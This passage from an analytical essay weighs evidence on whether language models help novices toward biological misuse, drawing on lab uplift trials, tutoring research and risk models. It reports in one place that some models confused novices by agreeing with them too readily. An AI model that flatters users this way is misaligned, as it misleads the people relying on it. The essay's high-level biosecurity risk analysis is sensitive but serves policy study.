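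But the trial would probably have detected an effect as large as the one at a desk. An odds ratio of 4.16 would raise a success rate of 6.6% to about 23%. The upper limit of the trial's 95% interval for the main outcome puts the AI group's rate at 2.62 times the internet group's, or about 17%. The benefit was therefore probably smaller in the laboratory than at a desk, not just harder to detect.

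The control groups also differed in scientific background and time. Most people answering the written questions at a desk knew little science and had at most a few hours for each one. In the laboratory trial, half the participants studied biology, and everyone had eight weeks to search, try something and search again. A biology student with eight weeks may lose only a day to an obstacle that would stop a film graduate with one afternoon. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the participants and their time limits rather than from the contrast between desk work and manual work.

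Errors by the models also held people back, sometimes before they had touched any equipment. In the molecular cloning task, participants had to choose the right starting materials and method before beginning any lab work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct materials, but only 12 of them succeeded, which made it look as though most had failed for lack of manual skill.

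*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by researchers at SecureBio and RAND, examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Many of the 56 participants had requested several possible materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both suitable materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded (41%), which is 21% of all 56. The analysis also found that the models had often given incorrect advice.

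The participants had little chance of noticing a mistake. Even in the desk trial, novices with AI were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% confident. A wrong answer in that trial affected only one question, but a wrong choice at the start of laboratory work can waste days of careful work, and the resulting failure looks much the same as one caused by clumsy technique.

Novices may also not have known what to ask. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph could have revealed a problem they didn't know how to describe. But people who uploaded more images or used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture. Either using the models well mattered more than using them often, or the models could not have helped much more.

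Some skills are also easier to show than to describe. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and the AI group still watched videos often. The control group had YouTube too, which helps to explain the small difference between the groups. If handling cells is best learned by watching someone do it, both groups had the most useful public source, and it needed little further integration.

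Between the second and last weeks of the trial, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that the models would have helped.

The researchers expected tacit knowledge to make cell culture difficult to learn without a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that people can learn basic laboratory techniques within weeks, and that only expert judgment takes years. The cell culture result supports the claim about basic techniques, but it also means that many novices could learn cell culture from public sources without AI.

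### Newer models

Developers have also run uplift trials, mostly with desk tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic found notable uplift among novices on planning tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models, and that this contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. They add that earlier uplift trials were very small, some with only eight to ten participants.

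Anthropic's later trials tested people who already knew biology. In a trial of Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, PhD-level participants with the model scored almost twice as high on a planning task as those with only the internet. The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a similar trial. Experts averaged 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it, and none of them produced a fully workable plan.

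In these tests, PhD-level biologists did much better with a model, even though they can follow its help and know how to search the literature. This is some evidence against the argument that anyone able to follow a model's help could have found the information just as easily. However, a company ran these tests on its own products, and they measured plans on paper.

Much of the published evidence on the newest models comes from tests without human participants. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes tests in which the model predicts the results of experiments, develops methods for analyzing data and carries out a simulated laboratory workflow by itself. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw laboratory data, and reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol. Such tests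 can show that a model has become better at biology, but they don't measure how much of that ability a novice can use.

No wet-lab trial of novices with 2026 models appears to be public yet. Cost is one obstacle, but staff time may be a bigger one. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, puts the cost of the eight-week trial at $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. But the trial also needed the full attention of four people for more than a year.

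Some indirect evidence suggests that a repeat of the study would show more uplift. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025, and that they handle badly written questions better. In the cloning task, 60 of the AI group's 77 members got as far as requesting materials, and 12 completed the task. If all 60 had started with the right materials and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed it. That would be a success rate of 32%, compared with 18% for the internet group.

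This is probably an overestimate, because the people who recognized good advice in 2025 may also have been better at lab work. A novice who gets perfect instructions from a newer model still has to carry them out, and 17 of the 29 people who had the right plan in 2025 failed.

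## How far the comparison with tutoring carries over to misuse

Nobody can run a trial on people who intend harm, so evidence from students and paid volunteers applies to misuse only by analogy. A misuser may differ from a student in motivation and training, and may have other material to read. A chatbot also differs from a human tutor, and an average score is a poor measure of whether anyone will manage something dangerous.

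Premise 2, read literally, says that integrating public information never adds ability. The physics novices learned much more from a tutor than from a text, so that claim is false whatever is true of misusers. The two more careful claims are that integration helps too little to matter and that it doesn't help with the hard steps. Either could be false of students but true of misusers.

### Motivation and training

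School trials probably understate how much a tutor can help someone who wants one. The median student with Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, wrote to it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Someone working on their own project has a reason to ask for help whenever they make a mistake.

Determined people use a tutor more, but they also get more out of a book, so they need the tutor less. VanLehn and colleagues suggest that students keep going with a human tutor partly to avoid offending the tutor. A misuser who would have persisted anyway gains nothing from that pressure, and users feel little of it with a chatbot.

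In the eight-week laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues paid people by the hour, with a bonus for finishing, so participants had good reasons to try. Those with AI sent the 2025 models an average of 23 prompts a day, but they completed the core tasks no more often than the control group.

Training probably matters more than motivation. Someone who has never studied biology resembles the physics novices, while a trained biologist resembles the students who had already taken physics and learned as much by reading as from tutoring. In *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer on the tools of fall 2023, Batalis similarly wrote that beginners may use a chatbot to translate jargon, while experts don't need that help and can only use it to speed up routine work. Later results don't fit this so well, since PhD-level biologists scored almost twice as high on a planning task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet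 alone. One possible reason is that a specialist in one part of biology is close to a beginner in another.

Experts disagree about which misusers to worry about. Transformer reports that people with a motive rarely have the expertise, so the tutoring analogy applies most naturally to untrained individuals. But most of the biosecurity experts it interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson as saying that the field is "overly focused" on a lone terrorist with a virus and gives too little attention to states and organized groups.

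A state can hire people who already understand the literature, so the claim that integration helps too little to matter is more plausible for a state program than for an untrained individual. But the results with PhD-level biologists are a reason to doubt the claim even for states.

### What else there is to read

Scientists write research papers for other specialists, so a novice who reads them faces the same mismatch between the text's level and the reader's that made tutors so useful in the physics experiments.

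Novices can start with introductory material, however. Batalis points out that hundreds of thousands of American high school students take Advanced Placement Biology each year, creating demand for free courses and videos in plain language. Universities publish introductions for students who are new to a laboratory, and equipment makers publish guides for their customers. Batalis concludes that "the barrier to scientific information is not high, even for beginners", but treats success in the laboratory as a separate matter.

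Such material plays the same role in basic biology as the rewritten course did in the physics experiments, where it almost eliminated the tutor's advantage. This may be why more than half of the internet group in the laboratory trial learned cell culture without AI. The claim that integration helps too little to matter is therefore quite strong for widely taught techniques.

The claim that AI adds nothing by explaining public information is much weaker for specialized questions, which few people have explained to beginners. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, for example, novices scored more than five times as high on virology troubleshooting with AI as without it.

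People on the internet also answer questions. In their trial, Hong and colleagues let participants read discussion forums but not post on them, and blocked email and messaging. A hobbyist can describe a failed experiment to someone who once made the same mistake, so the trial may overstate how much AI adds for hobbyists. Its rules are closer to the situation of a misuser, who can ask strangers less freely because the questions might expose the project. A chatbot offers more privacy than a forum, though the company that runs it may monitor conversations.

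### A tutor that refuses, makes mistakes and cannot see

The human tutors in the physics experiments wanted their students to succeed, but an AI company may train its model to refuse to help. Hong and colleagues used models without the usual safety filters, so their participants may have had more help than the public would get. However, Scale AI says in its summary of the desk trial that refusals had little apparent effect. Newcomers to a laboratory ask many of the same questions whatever the project is for, so a filter that blocked those questions would also block students.

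Refusals reduce uplift, but they don't support premise 2, because a model that refuses withholds the explanation whether or not it would have been useful. A skeptic who relies on refusals is arguing that safeguards work, and has given up the claim that repackaged information is harmless.

Mistakes are a bigger problem for the analogy. By mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR. Yet novices with access to o3 gained little in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is partly because experts write the test questions in technical language. Experts can also spot wrong answers and ask precise follow-up questions, which novices may be unable to do. Transformer describes a similar pattern in safety tests of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The models generally helped experts work faster but confused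 novices by agreeing with them too readily, leaving out detail and showing poor strategic judgment.

Human tutoring has often helped the weakest students most, but this pattern may not carry over to AI if AI helps most when users can check its answers. The people who gain most might then be partly trained, with enough knowledge to catch a mistake but not enough to manage alone.

A chatbot also can't watch the user's hands, so however much it knows, it won't notice something the user hasn't reported. For novices doing lab work with mid-2025 models, the claim that integration helps too little to matter is still tenable, though the trial was too small to establish it. The claim becomes harder to defend as models make fewer mistakes.

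### Averages and rare successes

Schools want to raise average scores, whereas the danger of misuse depends on whether anyone completes the whole task.

If ability follows a normal curve and the task requires ability three standard deviations above average, a modest gain shared by everyone greatly increases the number of people who can do it. Unequal gains can have very different effects, as the last two rows of the table show.

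| Who gains | Average gain (*d*) | Share who can do the task | Compared with no help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0 | 0.135% | – |
| Everyone gains 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.35% | 2.6 times as many |
| Everyone gains 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.4% | 10 times as many |
| Everyone gains 2.0 | 2.0 | 15.9% | 118 times as many |
| People below average gain 0.8, shrinking steadily to nothing at 2 above average | 0.64 | 0.135% | No change |
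| Only people already 2 or more above average gain 0.8 | 0.02 | 1.4% | 10 times as many |

An average gain of 0.64, larger than most tutoring programs achieve, produces no additional successes if the gains shrink to nothing among the most able people. If only the most able gain, the number of successes rises tenfold, but the average rises by just 0.02, which is too small for a trial of ordinary size to detect.

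The evidence on who gains is mixed. Bloom thought that tutoring did nothing for the best students, and at Middlebury College the highest scores hardly changed when students could use ChatGPT. In Sierra Leone, the stronger students gained most from Gemini. Hong and colleagues found no significant differences in the benefit in cell culture based on participants' nonverbal reasoning or their earlier experience with biology or language models, but with 153 people they could have detected only large differences.

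No trial has measured gains at ability levels anywhere near three standard deviations above the average. A random group of 77 people, the size of the AI group in the laboratory trial, would have only about a one in ten chance of including someone that able. Researchers would need roughly 8,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of such people from 0.135% to 0.35%. Abilities also may not follow a normal curve that far from the average.

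In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Righetti (2025) assumes from the start that gains are unequal. The report estimates the risk that an individual or a group of up to five people causes an epidemic. Righetti imagines a future model that can coach people in laboratory work and planning, and estimates what share of people could make a virus in a laboratory. The last column converts each change into standard deviations.

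| Background | Number of people | Able without AI | Able with AI | Equivalent gain (*d*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PhD in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 0.6 |
| Bachelor's degree in science or engineering | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 1.1 |
| Other | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 0.8 |

On these figures, the model would add about 30,000 capable PhDs and nearly four million capable people from other groups. Individual PhDs would still be the most likely to succeed, but the other groups are much larger.

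The figures are for a hypothetical model and assume much larger gains than anyone has measured in the laboratory. The difference in cell culture was about 0.36 standard deviations, and there was no sign of a gain for the whole core sequence. Skeptics can fairly say that the 2025 models fell far short of Righetti's scenario, but they can't conclude from a small average gain that the help was too small to matter, because the average is weak evidence about the people closest to succeeding.

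### When every step has to work

A project with several steps can fail at any of them. Suppose a project has five steps and a person has a 50% chance of getting through each of the first four. Help raises those four chances to 90% but does nothing for the fifth step. If the steps are independent, the chances of finishing are:

| Chance at the fifth step | Finishes without help | Finishes with help |
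| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3.1% | 33% |
| 1% | 0.06% | 0.66% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, help makes success about ten times as likely. In the last row it makes no difference, even though the person gets much better at four of the five steps and would look much more capable on a test of those four. So the claim that integration doesn't help with the hard steps is decisive only if one of those steps is impossible.

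The steps may not be independent, which would strengthen the skeptics' case. Suppose one general ability determines who can do each step, and the first four steps require an ability one standard deviation above the average while the fifth requires three. Everyone who can do the fifth step can already do the others, so making the first four trivial would not increase the number of people who can complete the project. Real projects probably fall somewhere between this case and full independence.

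*Who Should We Fear More*, a paper in the journal Health Security, explores a model in which powerful actors are rare and an actor's chance of passing each step rises with power. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on who succeeds.

The number of steps also affects who the likely culprit is. Suppose there are 100 amateurs for every expert, and that amateurs pass each step half the time and experts 90% of the time. If everyone attempts the same project, experts account for 78% of the successes when it has ten steps, but only 6% when it has three. The paper reaches the same general conclusion, that weaker actors can quickly overtake stronger ones as steps disappear. A model that did some of the steps for its user would therefore shift the risk toward amateurs more than a model that only explained the steps.

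In the laboratory trial, the AI group did better on individual steps but did not finish more projects. A few novices in each group completed the core tasks, so those tasks were possible. But Hong and colleagues supplied an equipped laboratory and the necessary materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. If there is a step that novices can't get past, the trial may have left it out.

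### Which step stops people

Skeptics usually say that the real limits are intent, materials and the difficulty of making anything, and that an explanation removes none of them.

The argument from intent starts from how rare attacks are. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history is the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. David Manheim, who founded a nonprofit concerned with long-term risks, told Transformer that "most people don't want to do terrorism". If so many people have the knowledge and hardly any misuse it, a lack of knowledge can't be the only thing preventing attacks.

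That is true, but it doesn't follow that spreading the knowledge is safe. Righetti's estimates imply that about 30,000 PhDs could already make a virus. If 0.3 in a million of them try in a given year, as Righetti assumes, there would be about one attempt every 110 years. We therefore shouldn't expect to have seen such an attack by a PhD, even if lack of knowledge were stopping everyone else. The expected number of attempts is the number of people able to make a virus multiplied by the share who would try, so if many more people were able to, even a tiny share could be a serious problem.

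AI could also change people's intent. Batalis suggests that people who had thought they couldn't make a bioweapon might try if they believed a chatbot made it easier, whether or not it did. Righetti assumes that people without a biology PhD would be twice as likely to try once they had capable AI.

Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* makes a better argument, based on attackers' intent. AI's help with planning also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier, so it doesn't yet give an attacker much more reason to choose biology. Greater ability might therefore not lead to more biological attacks. But the argument holds only if AI helps about equally with the alternatives, and it doesn't apply to someone who has already settled on a biological weapon.

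The claim that integration doesn't help with the hard steps is most convincing when the hard step is getting materials. A chatbot can explain what a substance does but can't supply it, and a seller who checks customers can turn away even a well-informed buyer. Manheim and Batalis both told Transformer that the most useful safeguards have little to do with AI. Knowledge still matters somewhat, since Righetti counts planning among the things a future model could coach, but access to materials depends much more on how well sellers and governments do their checks.

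History also supports the skeptics' argument that making things is hard. In 2003 a writer on biotechnology predicted that "the advent of the home molecular laboratory is not far off", and others warned that amateurs would soon have dangerous abilities. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a critique from 2014, lists this among the field's "myths". The low completion rates in the 2025 laboratory trial are further evidence for the skeptics' argument.

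The usual reply is that an adviser also helps with troubleshooting. The AI group's faster success at cell culture supports this, but for molecular cloning the evidence favors the skeptics. Hong and colleagues found that the AI group submitted its first request for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones. Better models might fix this, since the problem was an error in the advice rather than a limit on what advice can do.

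Many of the experts Righetti interviewed said that no single technical step blocks every attempt, and that removing any one barrier would not guarantee success. They compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. On this view, integration can matter without solving the hardest problem, because it makes some of the barriers easier to get through.

Righetti estimates that the hypothetical AI coach would raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by such an attack from 0.15% to 1.0%. The plausible range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%, which includes the possibility of no increase. Eleven reviewers, six specialists and five skilled forecasters, gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%.

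Judgments like these can be badly wrong. Before the laboratory trial's results were known, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Far fewer succeeded in both groups, and the AI group did no better than the internet group. Righetti's report relies on the same kind of judgment, so it is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for estimating the size of the risk.

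Automation could weaken the argument about manual skill even if AI tutoring doesn't improve. Some companies run cloud laboratories, where robots carry out experiments that customers request remotely. Transformer reports that many tasks are still too complex to automate fully, while Second Thoughts lists automated laboratories among the developments that could reduce the skill an attacker needs. As robots do more of the handling, more of the work becomes desk work, where AI has helped novices most. The skeptics' argument would then have to rely on intent, materials and the checks made by whoever runs the robots.
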